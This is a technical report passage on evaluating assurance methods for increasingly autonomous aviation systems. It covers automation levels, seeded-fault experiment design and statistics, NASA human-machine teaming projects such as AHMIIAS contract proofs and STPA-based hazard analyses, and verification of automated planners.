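ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (F3758-26, 2026) offers methods for analysing how a pilot and an aircraft divide functions between them. The analysis can cover one function or a whole trip, and can show whether someone has responsibility for a task without the authority to do it. The guide is for applicants who need to explain a highly automated aircraft to a regulator. It does not recommend any division of work, and following it does not demonstrate compliance with any rule. It assumes one pilot in command of one aircraft, so an evaluator studying one pilot with a fleet of drones would have to judge how much of it still applies.

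A delivery drone with a low battery illustrates how the regulators' scales correspond. In an *advised* design, the drone recommends a landing site to a remote pilot, who decides where to land and flies it there. In a *supervised* design, the drone picks a site and flies to it while the pilot watches and can override it. In a *fully automatic* design, the drone does this with nobody watching or able to intervene.

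| Low-battery response | JARUS | EASA, if it uses machine learning | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised | 1 | 1B | Assistive |
| Supervised | 3 | 2A or 2B | Supervised |
| Fully automatic | 5 | 3B | Autonomous |

A small change would reclassify the last design on all three scales. If the drone alerted a pilot when something went wrong, and the pilot could then take over, it would be at JARUS level 4 and EASA level 3A, and in the FAA's alternative category. The label "fully automatic" is therefore too vague for an evaluation unless the evaluator also records who can intervene and when.

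### The objection to a single level

The main objection to levels is that one number misdescribes a system whose functions are automated to different degrees. The drone might hold its height without help, recommend a landing site, and wait for the pilot's command before releasing a package. If an evaluator called it a level 3 drone and found that a new assurance method worked well on it, nobody could tell which of those functions the result applied to.

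This objection is usually associated with the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012). In a briefing, the board, which advises the US military, recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and work out which cognitive functions to give to the person and which to the computer. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, starts from the report and lists the idea that levels are scientifically useful as one of the myths.

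Levels of automation are still used, and the usual reply to the objection is to assign them to each function separately. The FAA insists that designers automate tasks rather than aircraft, and considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term for setting requirements. JARUS treats a drone's follow-me mode similarly. Sensing the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles can each have their own level, and the mode as a whole can have another.

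EASA takes nearly the opposite approach. It tells applicants to classify the main tasks that a person performs with the system, and warns that dividing these into small functions could make the level too high, because nobody was meant to supervise some of those functions. If several levels apply, the system gets the highest, and that level stays the same in every phase of flight. This makes sense for a regulator that wants one answer about which requirements a developer must meet, but it is a poor way to label test results, because a function that only gives advice can get the same level as one that acts without supervision. EASA distinguishes its fixed levels from automation scales on which the level can change during operation.

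Assigning levels by function only partly answers the objection. Five functions at three levels each can be combined in 243 ways, so an evaluator usually has to vary one function and hold the others fixed. The result may not carry over to other combinations, because functions interact. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, since the pilot has to predict their combined behavior in time to intervene. A list of levels also doesn't describe how the person and the machine work together, which the Defense Science Board thought designers often overlooked.

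### Two things to assure and one way of assuring

Human-machine teams, automated planners and runtime assurance are useful test cases because they challenge conventional assurance in different ways. Teams and planners are things to be assured, while runtime assurance is itself an assurance technique, though its monitor and backup also need assurance.

What a test measures depends on whether the new approach is applied to a planner or to runtime assurance. If the approach is a hazard analysis, a test on a planner measures whether it finds more of the planner's faults than the old analysis did. A test on runtime assurance measures whether it finds more of the faults in the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. That test doesn't measure whether the drone is safer with the monitor than without it, which is closer to assurance efficacy, because a hazard analysis could do very well on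 a monitor that adds little safety.

If engineers analyse a planner with the new method and then fly it with a monitor, a fall in crashes may be due to the monitor. To test the method fairly, they have to leave the monitor out or use the same one for both the new method and its comparison.

The levels also mean something slightly different for runtime assurance. A monitor has to switch without waiting for the pilot's permission, so the level of automation varies in the function it monitors and hardly at all in the monitor itself.

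### Designing the comparison

The evaluator starts with a *baseline*, the method that engineers would otherwise use, because almost any method would look good compared with no analysis. For the drone, the baseline could be the functional hazard assessment from the conventional route to certification. Both groups of analysts need the same design documents and the same number of hours. If one group had twice as long, it might find more faults just because it spent more time looking.

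The next step is to make a matrix with the test cases as rows and the levels as columns. The matrix below is for the drone example, and each row uses one invented fault. The planner is the software that chooses the landing site. When the battery charge falls to a set reserve, the monitor makes the drone descend and land where it is.

| Case and planted fault | Advised | Supervised | Fully automatic |
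|---|---|---|---|
| **Team:** the pilot's display shows the charge as it was two minutes ago | Pilot thinks there is time to finish the delivery and ignores good advice | Pilot cancels a landing that the drone was right to start | No pilot acts on the display, so the fault matters only if someone uses it to plan the next flight |
| **Planner:** the range estimate ignores headwind | Pilot may notice that the recommended site is too far away | Pilot has to notice in flight and override in time | Drone heads for a site it can't reach |
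| **Runtime assurance:** the reserve suits a new battery, not a worn one | Late landing if the pilot has ignored the advice | Late landing if the pilot has relied on the monitor to step in | No person can correct the planner, and the monitor acts too late |

Each row has the same fault in every column. If the faults differed between columns, a fall in the score from left to right could mean that the method works less well with more autonomy, or only that the faults on the right were harder to find. The top right cell shows that a fault can lose most of its importance when the person is removed. An evaluator may drop a cell like that, but only before the results come in.

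These are *seeded faults*, mistakes that the evaluator plants on purpose. In an ordinary design nobody knows how many faults there are, so an analyst who reports twelve might have found nearly all of them or hardly any. With seeded faults, the evaluator knows how many were planted and can estimate the percentage of faults that a method catches. That estimate can help support the prior in conservative Bayesian inference, but it holds only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

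The method's developers shouldn't write the seeded faults, since they would naturally think of the faults their method was built to find. Incident reports are a better source, as are mistakes that engineers discovered late in similar projects. The set should include missing and mistaken requirements as well as coding errors, because coding errors alone would leave out design mistakes like those in MCAS.

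The analysts should be independent of the method's inventors too. An inventor who gets good results may be drawing on years of practice that the written instructions leave out, and other engineers will have only the instructions. The evaluator trains the analysts, assigns them to the two methods at random, and doesn't tell them how many faults to expect. Each method needs several analysts, because with only one each, a method might do better just because a better engineer used it. Each column also needs different analysts, or people will recognise faults they have already seen at another level.

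The evaluator then fixes the measures in advance. The main one could be the share of seeded faults found, where "found" means that the analyst explained how the fault leads to harm. Someone who doesn't know which method produced a report should score it. The evaluator should also count false alarms, because an analyst who lists every conceivable failure would find all the seeded faults but give the design team a useless list. Analysts may also find real faults that nobody planted, which the evaluator should count separately. These counts don't measure risk directly, because they give a fault that could kill someone the same weight as one that slightly reduces a margin.

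Last, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a benefit has failed to generalise. The rule should start from the smallest gain that would justify using the method, which might be 15 percentage points. If the 95% confidence interval for the gain in a cell lies entirely above 15 points, the benefit holds there. If the interval lies entirely below, the benefit has failed to generalise to that cell, and a claim that the method works at every level is wrong even if the average gain is large. If the interval includes 15 points, the cell is undecided and needs more data. The lack of a statistically significant difference between the methods isn't enough to show failure, because a small test can easily miss a real gain.

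### How many faults are enough

Suppose analysts using the new method find 18 of 20 seeded faults, while analysts using the baseline find 12 of another 20. The gap of 30 percentage points between their success rates (90% and 60%) seems decisive.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good. The analysts found 30 of the 40 faults in total, and under this assumption chance alone would determine how those 30 were split between the two groups. A split of 18 and 12 in favour of the new method would have a probability of about 2.8%, and splits of 19 and 11 or 20 and 10 would add another 0.4%. The baseline would be equally likely to lead by the same margins, so the total doubles to a two-sided *p* of about 0.065. This is above the customary limit of 0.05, so a gap of 30 points could still be due to chance.

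One more find or a different test could change the result. If the new method had one more find, making it 19 against 12, *p* would fall to about 0.02. Pearson's chi-squared test, without a correction for small samples, gives 0.028 for the original figures. An evaluator who picks the test after seeing the data can therefore pick the conclusion, so the test should be fixed in advance along with the measures. Newcombe's method, which is common, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 53 points for the gain, so this cell would be undecided under the 15-point rule.

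More faults would help. If analysts found 36 of 40 faults with the new method and 24 of 40 with the baseline, the rates would still be 90% and 60%, but *p* would be below 0.01. For an 80% chance of a significant result at those true rates, an evaluator needs about 38 faults for each method, which means scoring 684 attempts to find a fault across the nine cells of the drone matrix. An evaluator would need still more faults to show that the gain shrinks from one column to the next, because the estimates in both columns are uncertain.

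Giving both methods the same faults halves the number of seeded faults needed, but Fisher's test no longer fits, because some faults are easy for everyone. The comparison then depends on the faults that only one method found. If the new method found all 12 that the baseline did, plus six more, an exact test for paired results gives a *p* of about 0.03. If it found eight that the baseline missed, but missed two that the baseline found, the totals are still 18 and 12, but *p* is about 0.11. Both calculations also treat the faults as independent trials, so they overstate the evidence if one gifted analyst made most of the finds.

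Testing many cells also raises the risk of a false positive. If a method gave no benefit anywhere, and each of the nine cells had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 37% chance of at least one apparently significant gain. An evaluator with a limited budget would do better to choose one main comparison beforehand and plant enough faults to settle it. For a claim about increasing autonomy, the comparison could be the planner row at the advised and fully automatic levels. Few people could invent 38 believable faults for one drone's low-battery response, so even this smaller test would probably need several drone designs.

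## Testing an approach on human-machine teams

Between 2021 and 2024, NASA funded three projects on assuring flights in which people and machines divide the work in unfamiliar ways. Collins Aerospace, working with the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technologies, applied formal proof to a pilot and a machine copilot. Penn State simulated a drone delivery service to see how well its members could check on one another, and its partner Iowa State extended a hazard analysis method. MIT extended the same method in a different direction. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues review all three projects in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* and describe no controlled comparison with a baseline for any of them. The projects therefore can't show how much assurance a method adds, but they show what kind of evidence it produces and the assumptions about people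 on which that evidence depends.

### Authority without responsibility

In a human-machine team, one member may have the authority to act while another is responsible for the result. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority-responsibility mismatch. It creates extra work because the responsible member has to monitor the one that acts. For example, electric aircraft that take off vertically can be hard to control as they slow down and shift from wing lift to rotor lift, so designers have proposed an automatic hover mode. If the machine decides when and how hard to slow down, the pilot is still responsible for the outcome and has to keep checking the displays to be ready to step in.

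*Beyond Human Error*, a project statement from the CRUSER robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, warns that military commanders will avoid even advanced machines if they can't trust the machines but remain responsible for them. It considers current assurance methods, including the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, inadequate for establishing that trust.

Specialists disagree about how well people can do this monitoring. Amy Pritchett, who led the Penn State project, told an AIAA conference that current designs hold people responsible and then give them a job they are fundamentally bad at, watching for rare failures (*Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Aerospace America, 2026). Neogi and colleagues point out that the 1951 Fitts report, often cited for this view, described humans only as poor *passive* monitors. If that is right,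 keeping the pilot active could improve monitoring, and an evaluator should test each design instead of assuming a fixed human limit.

### Formal proof for a pilot and a machine copilot

The Collins Aerospace project was called Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (AHMIIAS). In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) applied the project's method to a simulated AW609, a tiltrotor aircraft, with one pilot and a machine copilot. In the first of their two scenarios, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal while the aircraft's other position sensors, a lidar (which measures distance by laser) and an inertial unit, keep working. In the second, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, so the pilot aborts the landing and the copilot proposes other sites.

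The researchers took the team's requirements from *crew resource management*, the training that teaches airline crews to communicate and share decisions. They used two of its rules: a crew member who passes on information waits for an acknowledgement, and the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision. So when the GPS seems wrong, the copilot has to report it and wait for the pilot to agree or disagree. If the pilot disagrees, the aircraft must keep using the GPS.

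Next, they modelled the team in AADL, a language for describing the components of a system and the connections between them. The components include the pilot, the copilot, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. Engineers can't impose requirements on a person, so the model describes how they expect the pilot to behave. A display can enforce some of this behaviour, for example by greying out the abort option when the aircraft isn't landing.

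The researchers then used AGREE, an extension of AADL, to write *contracts*. A contract lists what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. Time in the model advances in steps, and active(t) is the sensor that the aircraft navigates by at step t. In ordinary notation, the copilot's contract for choosing that sensor is:

- active(t) = recommended(t − 1), if the copilot recommended a sensor at step t − 1 and the pilot agrees at step t that active(t − 1) is unreliable
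- active(t) = active(t − 1), otherwise

The pilot also has a contract, which is to answer "agree" or "disagree" about a sensor at step t if and only if the copilot reported that sensor unreliable at step t − 1. For example, if the GPS fails at step 10, the copilot reports it and recommends the lidar. If the pilot agrees at step 11, the aircraft navigates by lidar from then on.

AGREE checks mathematically whether the contracts together imply the properties the team should have. It doesn't look inside the components, which keeps the proof manageable for large systems. The researchers proved nine properties, including that the active sensor never changes when the pilot disagrees with the copilot. Another is that the aircraft navigates by an unreliable sensor only if the pilot has rejected the copilot's warning, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step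 earlier.

The copilot counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. This tests only whether sensors agree. If the lidar and the inertial unit drifted together, the copilot would count both as reliable and report a correct GPS as unreliable, without breaking any contract.

The researchers also had to show that the copilot's software does what its contract requires. They built the copilot in Soar, a system for creating agents from if-then rules. One rule proposes a take-off action if the aircraft is in vertical flight mode and the throttle is below 0.9. They wrote a translator that converts such rules into the language of nuXmv, a *model checker*, which searches a model's possible behaviour for a sequence of states that violates a property. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing, with sequences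 of up to 140 steps.

The model checker, nuXmv, also needed a description of how the aircraft and its sensors behave, which the researchers took from the X-Plane flight simulator. Without this description, nuXmv produced counterexamples such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle, and sensors that recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. An engineer can dismiss the first, but the second is plausible, because a GPS signal could recover in the gap between two buildings. The proof therefore depends on how realistic the description is.

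### What the proofs and simulations found

Formal verification and simulation together exposed nine errors:

| Location | Errors | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's rules | 5 | Ignored the pilot's answer about a sensor; ignored the pilot's choice after an aborted landing; didn't reset the abort command; let the throttle exceed its maximum; didn't check a new sensor before recommending it |
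| Copilot's requirements | 1 | Misplaced parentheses in the rule for recommending a sensor |
| Pilot's expected behaviour | 1 | Choice of landing site came one step too late |
| Translation to nuXmv | 2 | Translated a Soar state that needed no translation; gave some variables the wrong numerical type |

Several of these would matter in flight. A copilot that ignores the pilot's answer defeats the purpose of the team's requirements. The throttle error came from a missing equals sign, so the rules covered values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself.

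The translation errors show how a proof can create false confidence. Because one variable was declared wrongly, the properties that should have failed all passed. The researchers noticed the problem because some properties were proved immediately; otherwise, they could have reported worthless proofs.

Seven of the nine errors were in the team's design and two came from the assurance method itself. These figures don't show whether the method is better than an ordinary review. The researchers alternated between simulation and proof, so the errors found can't all be credited to the proofs, and a careful reader might have spotted the error in the parentheses. The researchers also didn't seed any faults, so the number of errors that remained is unknown.

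The proof about the team also doesn't fully match the proof about the software. The contracts refer to a recommended sensor, but the Soar agent doesn't represent one, because the researchers developed the two in parallel. They therefore checked the closest equivalent, that the copilot doesn't change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. An agent could satisfy this and still switch from one faulty sensor to another. When the researchers compared the contracts with the agent, they found that the copilot didn't check the new sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend building future software from the contracts and keeping the two consistent.

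### Why the proof depends on the pilot

The result is conditional. If the copilot and the pilot both keep their contracts, the team has the nine properties. Suppose again that the copilot reports the GPS as unreliable at step 10 and recommends a working lidar. The contracts give these outcomes for the property that limits the use of unreliable sensors:

| Pilot at step 11 | Sensor in use | Does the property hold? |
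|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Lidar | Yes |
| Disagrees | GPS | Yes, even if the GPS is wrong |
| Doesn't answer | GPS | No |

The property fails if the pilot stays silent, even if the copilot has done everything its contract requires. It still holds if the pilot wrongly disagrees, because the proof is about respecting the pilot's authority, not whether the pilot is right.

The 2021 paper left late answers to future work. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project later used a tool called AMASE to analyse faults such as a delayed response. This kind of analysis can show which properties still hold when a pilot answers late, but someone still has to find out how often that happens.

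An evaluator would normally test pilots' responses in a simulator. Suppose 30 pilots each face one GPS failure and all respond in time. If the chance of a late response is p, the chance of seeing none in 30 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 9.5%. The trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that pilots are late less than about 9.5% of the time. A single late response would have raised that bound to about 15%. To get the bound below one in a thousand, the evaluator would need about 3,000 trials with no late responses.

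If the GPS failed on one flight in a hundred, a 9.5% chance of a late answer would leave the aircraft with a bad sensor and no timely decision on about one flight in a thousand. The 9.5% applies only to pilots and conditions like those in the trials. Thirty trials with the same pilot would mostly measure that pilot's performance, and pilots in a simulator may expect a failure.

Conventional safety analysis also relies on the pilot, as the FAA's treatment of crew responses shows, but a contract makes that assumption explicit enough to test. Neogi and colleagues argue that an analyst shouldn't count on a pilot who lacks the time, awareness or skill to respond. For example, it is unclear whether a pilot could do anything about a catastrophic fault in the software that controls an aircraft's eight rotors. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked SAE's committees to address such human factors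 in safety assessment. A subcommittee has begun drafting reports, but the industry still has no well-established guidance on validating assumptions about the crew.

### A copilot that learns

In a later version, the copilot learned when the pilot wanted a warning about position errors during landing. The researchers used *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent adjusts its preferences according to rewards. A script simulated the pilot, and its responses determined whether each reward was positive or negative.

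Neogi and colleagues had no principled way to decide when to end the copilot's training, a decision they call "more an art than a science", so they ran 50 trials and tracked its preferences. After about 35 trials, the value of the rule for giving an alert settled near 1.70 and the value of the rule for withholding one settled near −1.60. The final values depended on the initial ones, and a different stopping criterion could have produced different alert thresholds.

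Once the values settle, learning is no longer changing the agent much, but the agent may not have learned the right preference. A real pilot may also respond less consistently than a script, so 35 trials is a poor estimate of how long learning would take in service. The researchers found that false alarms fell when the copilot could learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and different phases of flight.

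Davis reports that the project proved each requirement again for the learning version, which is evidence that adding a learning function need not invalidate the earlier guarantees. But none of the nine team properties specifies how large an error should trigger an early warning, so a copilot could satisfy all nine and still warn too often or too late.

### Simulating who can catch a fault

Penn State studied the AHMIIAS proof's assumption that the responsible person has the time and information to respond. Pritchett's group modelled a service that delivers cookies by small drone, with remote operators who can't see the aircraft. One simulated day had several human and machine agents, five vehicles and 30 missions, totalling 60 flights. The researchers gave one vehicle a degraded battery. If nobody noticed, it would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight.

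The researchers varied the number of agents, how much each could handle, and how the team divided authority and responsibility. Whenever one agent had authority for an action and another was responsible for it, the simulation could add a monitoring task for the responsible agent. They compared three forms of monitoring, which they called basic, full and extended, and measured the workload and information each required. They also examined how often each form could detect the bad battery and how often it would raise a false alarm.

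None of the three forms of monitoring was perfect. Accuracy varied significantly with who had which information and when they checked. Neogi and colleagues give no detection rates, so their account doesn't show which form did best or by how much. They report that monitoring increased workload and the amount of information agents had to exchange. Busy agents put off their checks until the checks were too late to help. In ordinary operation a missed check usually has no consequences, so nobody notices the habit. Airline crews have some protection against this because crew resource management explicitly requires them to monitor, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of team may need a similar rule.

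Accuracy also depended on the standard the monitor used. A monitor could compare the battery with an operational objective, such as having enough charge for the next flight, or with an idealised model of how the process should go. Comparing it with the model might reveal a weak battery earlier, but could also flag harmless differences. False alarms matter in a service like this because most checks are of healthy vehicles. If the five vehicles shared the 60 flights equally, the four healthy ones would make 48 of them. A false-alarm rate of 5% per flight would then produce two or three false alarms a day, while only one vehicle had a fault.

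A simulation of this kind lets researchers easily try many divisions of work and find those in which nobody could have caught the fault in time. It provides weaker evidence that a real team would catch the fault, because simulated agents follow the work model the researchers gave them. The study also used only one kind of fault, and a division of work that reveals a slowly failing battery may not help with a rotor that stops suddenly.

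### Finding hazards when nothing has failed

Proofs and simulations cover only the situations that someone has put in the model. Hazard analysis should find those situations first. The Iowa State and MIT teams both built on *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method that MIT's Nancy Leveson proposed. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, sends commands to a process and receives feedback. An accident can happen even when every component is working, if a command is wrong for the circumstances.

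An analyst using STPA first defines the losses and hazards, then draws the controllers and the connections between them. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst looks for causes. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give the example of an operator who approves plans for a fleet of drones and might approve one after it has stopped serving the mission. One possible cause is software that updates its plans so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one.

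The Iowa State work addresses a weakness of formal verification. In *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, Sun and Fleming (2022) explain that verification can't be trusted to establish safety if the model omits a dangerous situation. They also see two weaknesses in STPA. It requires analysts to redraw an existing design as a control structure, which takes judgment and can introduce inconsistencies, and it gives them little help with finding causes. Their version, STPA+, derives the design from the hazards so that engineers can then verify it.

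STPA+ begins with limits on when an action may start and stop, which analysts often overlook. Sun and Fleming give the example of a car merging into traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car can wait until second 6 to start merging but must start by second 8 to avoid running out of lane, and that traffic leaves a safe gap only between seconds 3 and 7. The car can then start safely at any time in that gap, but if it waits until second 6, it has only one second left to begin. A rule that set only a minimum distance from other cars would not capture this deadline.

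The method then limits the model to what the vehicle can do and records the assumptions behind each limit. In another of Sun and Fleming's examples, an electric aircraft descends to a landing pad at a constant angle. Suppose its controller can hold an angle of 4 to 9 degrees, provided the battery has enough charge and the crosswind is light. The airframe can descend at up to 8 degrees with the expected payload and elevation, and the landing site requires at least 6 degrees to keep aircraft clear of a neighbouring pad. Any angle from 6 to 8 degrees is therefore acceptable. But if the site opens its backup pad in an emergency, aircraft have to descend more steeply. If the minimum rose to 8.5 degrees, the aircraft would have no acceptable angle, even though nothing on board had failed.

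Finally, STPA+ lists five ways in which a controller's decision can be unsafe without a component failure:

- No safe decision is available.
- A decision was safe, but conditions have changed.
- The decision comes too late.
- A delay means that the decision no longer fits the state of the vehicle.
- The calculation behind the decision is wrong.

Sun and Fleming propose a template of 33 main decisions and 12 supporting ones that applies to people, machines and teams. They postpone the details and leave wrong calculations to other methods. An analyst who used the template on the AHMIIAS copilot would have had to consider that the pilot might answer late before attempting the proof. Sun and Fleming claim that a controller built from the template will address every dangerous situation that can arise without a failure, but they support this with worked examples rather than a test of what analysts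 miss.

### Unsafe combinations of commands

Analysts use MIT's extension, STPA-Teaming, to look for commands that become dangerous in combination. Suppose a pilot and a machine can each command a climb away from a blocked landing pad. The pilot can safely do nothing if the machine climbs. If both do nothing because each leaves the climb to the other, the aircraft may hit the obstacle. An analyst who examined only the pilot's commands couldn't tell these cases apart.

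If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analyst also considers eight possible orders in which one controller starts or ends a command before the other does. Three controllers with three commands each would have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, even before considering timing. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to manage the growing number of combinations and automate part of the search.

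The analyst then looks for causes in nine patterns of collaboration. Controllers may need to keep a shared understanding, coordinate directly, or help each other complete a control loop. They may share authority, transfer it, or change who has it as the situation develops. The chain of command, the team's membership and the links between members can also change.

The MIT researchers classified 101 interactions between components of aerospace systems to see whether designers use these patterns. The interactions ranged from collision-avoidance systems that coordinate between aircraft to ground stations that would help a single airline pilot. All nine patterns appeared in the sample, and systems not yet in service had more of them on average than systems already in use. Kopeikin and colleagues caution that the survey is not a representative quantitative analysis of all systems. Neogi and colleagues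 report that most of the examples came from the team's reading on teamwork, which probably features unusually collaborative designs. The survey is therefore good evidence that designers are proposing these patterns, but weak evidence of how common they are.

In his MIT doctoral thesis, Kopeikin (2024) applied STPA-Teaming to crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones and found causes of hazards that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is not a controlled comparison, because Kopeikin invented the method and others had already analysed the system. The method also still depends on the analyst. Neogi and colleagues note that analysts use rules of thumb to find new causes and that a general template would make this easier.

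### From advice to acting alone

Most of this evidence doesn't compare levels of automation directly. The AHMIIAS copilot mainly advises, since the pilot decides whether to change sensors and where to land. Penn State did vary how the team divided its work, but the published summary doesn't separate the results by level. The table therefore sets out what each method could establish at each level, and only part of it has been put to use:

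| Method | Machine advises | Machine shares control | Machine acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract proof | The machine respects the pilot's decisions, if the pilot answers on time | Commands don't conflict, if both partners keep their contracts | The machine keeps its contract, if its sensors and surroundings behave as modelled |
| Monitoring simulation | Whether the pilot has time and information to check the advice | Whether the partners can check each other, and at what cost in workload | Whether another machine could detect a fault in time |
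| STPA+ | Deadlines for the advice and the pilot's decision | Late or outdated decisions by either partner | Situations in which the machine has no safe decision or decides too late |
| STPA-Teaming | Misunderstandings between pilot and machine | Gaps, overlaps and failed transfers of authority | Little, unless several machines work together |

Shared control is the hardest case for a proof, because the contracts must cover both partners acting, neither acting, and authority passing from one to the other. STPA-Teaming could supply the list of combinations to cover. Evaluators would also need more simulator trials to support contracts that include more human behaviour.

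A machine that acts alone can be easier to prove things about because the proof needs fewer assumptions about people. If the AHMIIAS copilot changed sensors without asking, a pilot's failure to respond could no longer violate the property about unreliable sensors, and the evaluator wouldn't need to measure response times. But the aircraft would lose the pilot's protection against mistakes in the copilot's own test of reliability. If the lidar and the inertial unit drifted together, the copilot would abandon a correct GPS, and the pilot couldn't overrule it.

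## Testing an approach on automated planners

The AHMIIAS copilot chose among responses that engineers had written into its rules. An automated planner builds its own sequence of actions, possibly one no engineer has seen. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to test the planner, the information it works from, or each plan it produces.

### How a planner works

A planner starts from a description of the current state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can start, and *effects*, which it makes true or false. Suppose a Mars rover is at site A with its arm extended and its motors cold, and scientists want a photograph of site B:

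| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Stow arm | Arm extended | Arm stowed |
| Heat motors | Motors cold | Motors warm |
| Drive to B | At A, arm stowed, motors warm | At B, no longer at A |
| Photograph B | At B | Photograph taken |

The planner searches by trying actions whose preconditions hold, working out the state each would produce, and repeating this until it reaches the goal. At first the rover can only stow its arm or heat its motors. Once it has done both, it can drive, and then it can take the photograph.

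In set notation, a state s is the set of facts that are true. An action a can start if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of facts the action makes false and add(a) is the set of facts it makes true. A plan is valid if every action can start in the state left by the actions before it and the final state includes the goal.

Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, separate the *engine*, the general-purpose software that searches, from the *domain model*, which describes a particular spacecraft and its mission. The table of actions above is a small domain model. The plan itself also needs assurance, and so does the *executive*, the software that carries the plan out. A fault in any of the four can ruin a mission, and each calls for a different check:

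| What needs assurance | Example of a fault | Suitable check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model | Driving doesn't require a stowed arm | Model checking and expert review | Dangers that nobody thought to specify |
| Engine | The search never ends | Proof about the algorithm | Mistakes in the domain model |
| Plan | The rover drives before its motors are warm | Independent plan validation | Mistakes in the domain model |
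| Executive | It waits forever for a signal | Model checking of the code | Errors in code that nobody checked |

### Checking the model, the engine and the plan

If a modeller forgot that driving requires a stowed arm, the planner could leave out the stowing step. A model checker would catch this by exploring every state that the actions can reach, but only if an engineer had thought to state separately that the rover must never drive with its arm extended. The example has four yes-or-no facts, so it has at most 16 states. Twenty such facts would give at most about a million, which a computer can still search completely. The check's result would hold for every plan that any planning engine could make from that model.

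Writing the model correctly is hard because experts on the planner usually aren't experts on the spacecraft. For Remote Agent, an experimental NASA planner, software researchers wrote the models with help from spacecraft engineers. Freed and colleagues report that this took many attempts, partly because the engineers' understanding of the spacecraft kept changing. They expect later missions to take less effort because those missions could reuse a validated engine and check only a new model that experts can read.

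A proof can establish that the engine is *sound*, meaning that it returns only valid plans, that it is *complete*, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, or that it always stops searching. Engineers sometimes give up completeness on purpose. For example, a *greedy* scheduler places the most important activity first and never moves it. If a drive could happen in the morning or the afternoon, but a photograph only in the morning, the scheduler might give the morning to the drive and drop the photograph, which would make the schedule safe but wasteful.

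A plan validator checks one finished plan at a time. VAL, a widely used validator, reads the domain model, the starting state, the goal and the plan. It steps through the actions and reports any whose preconditions don't hold. Checking a plan is far easier than finding one. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 actions, but the validator has to follow only one. The validator should share no code with the engine, so that a single bug can't affect both. But it uses the same domain model as the engine, so it would accept the plan to drive with the arm extended.

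These checks also leave out the connections between the planner and the software around it. Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, studied a planner and executive that engineers were adding to a small satellite already in orbit. An assurance case led them to focus on those connections, and they analysed the associated hazards in six meetings of about an hour each. They confirmed that existing protections covered the known hazards, and found one protection that needed particular care. They also found potential hazards in advanced features that the first experiments wouldn't use. A mission that reuses a validated engine could encounter such hazards if it turns on a feature that earlier missions left off.

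### Searching for likely failures

Engineers simulate the whole system to find faults that appear only when its parts run together. Random simulation is inefficient if failures are rare. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to steer the simulation toward failures. Brat's *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* describes AdaStress, NASA's software for this, as finding the most likely path to a failure.

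Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind, and let sₜ be the state of the system at that step. The method looks for the disturbances x₁, …, x_T that maximise

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the method looks for the most likely series of events that ends in failure. For example, a delivery drone might run out of charge after one extreme gust with a probability of 10⁻⁸, or after three moderate gusts with a probability of 10⁻² each. The three moderate gusts have a combined probability of 10⁻⁶, so the search should select them. An engineer who tested only extreme weather would miss this more likely failure.

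The method doesn't give the total probability of failure, because many other paths may also lead to failure. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the search doesn't sample conditions at their natural frequency and so the usual calculation from failure-free trials doesn't apply. Brat reports that GE has built AdaStress into its own testing tools, which is evidence that engineers find it useful, but he doesn't say how many failures it found that other tests missed.

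### Why testing covers so little

Suppose a planner's starting state has 20 yes-or-no variables and operators choose five goals from a list of 15. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 starting states and 3,003 sets of goals, so the planner could face about 3.1 billion different problems. Testing them all at one per second would take about 100 years. Model checking the domain model is much easier because the checker explores about a million states once instead of running the planning engine on every problem.

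*Pairwise testing* is a common way to choose a small set of tests that together include every combination of values for every pair of variables. With 20 variables, each test includes one combination for each of the 190 pairs, so eight well-chosen tests are enough. Fewer than 50 tests can also include every pair of goals, and every goal with both values of every variable.

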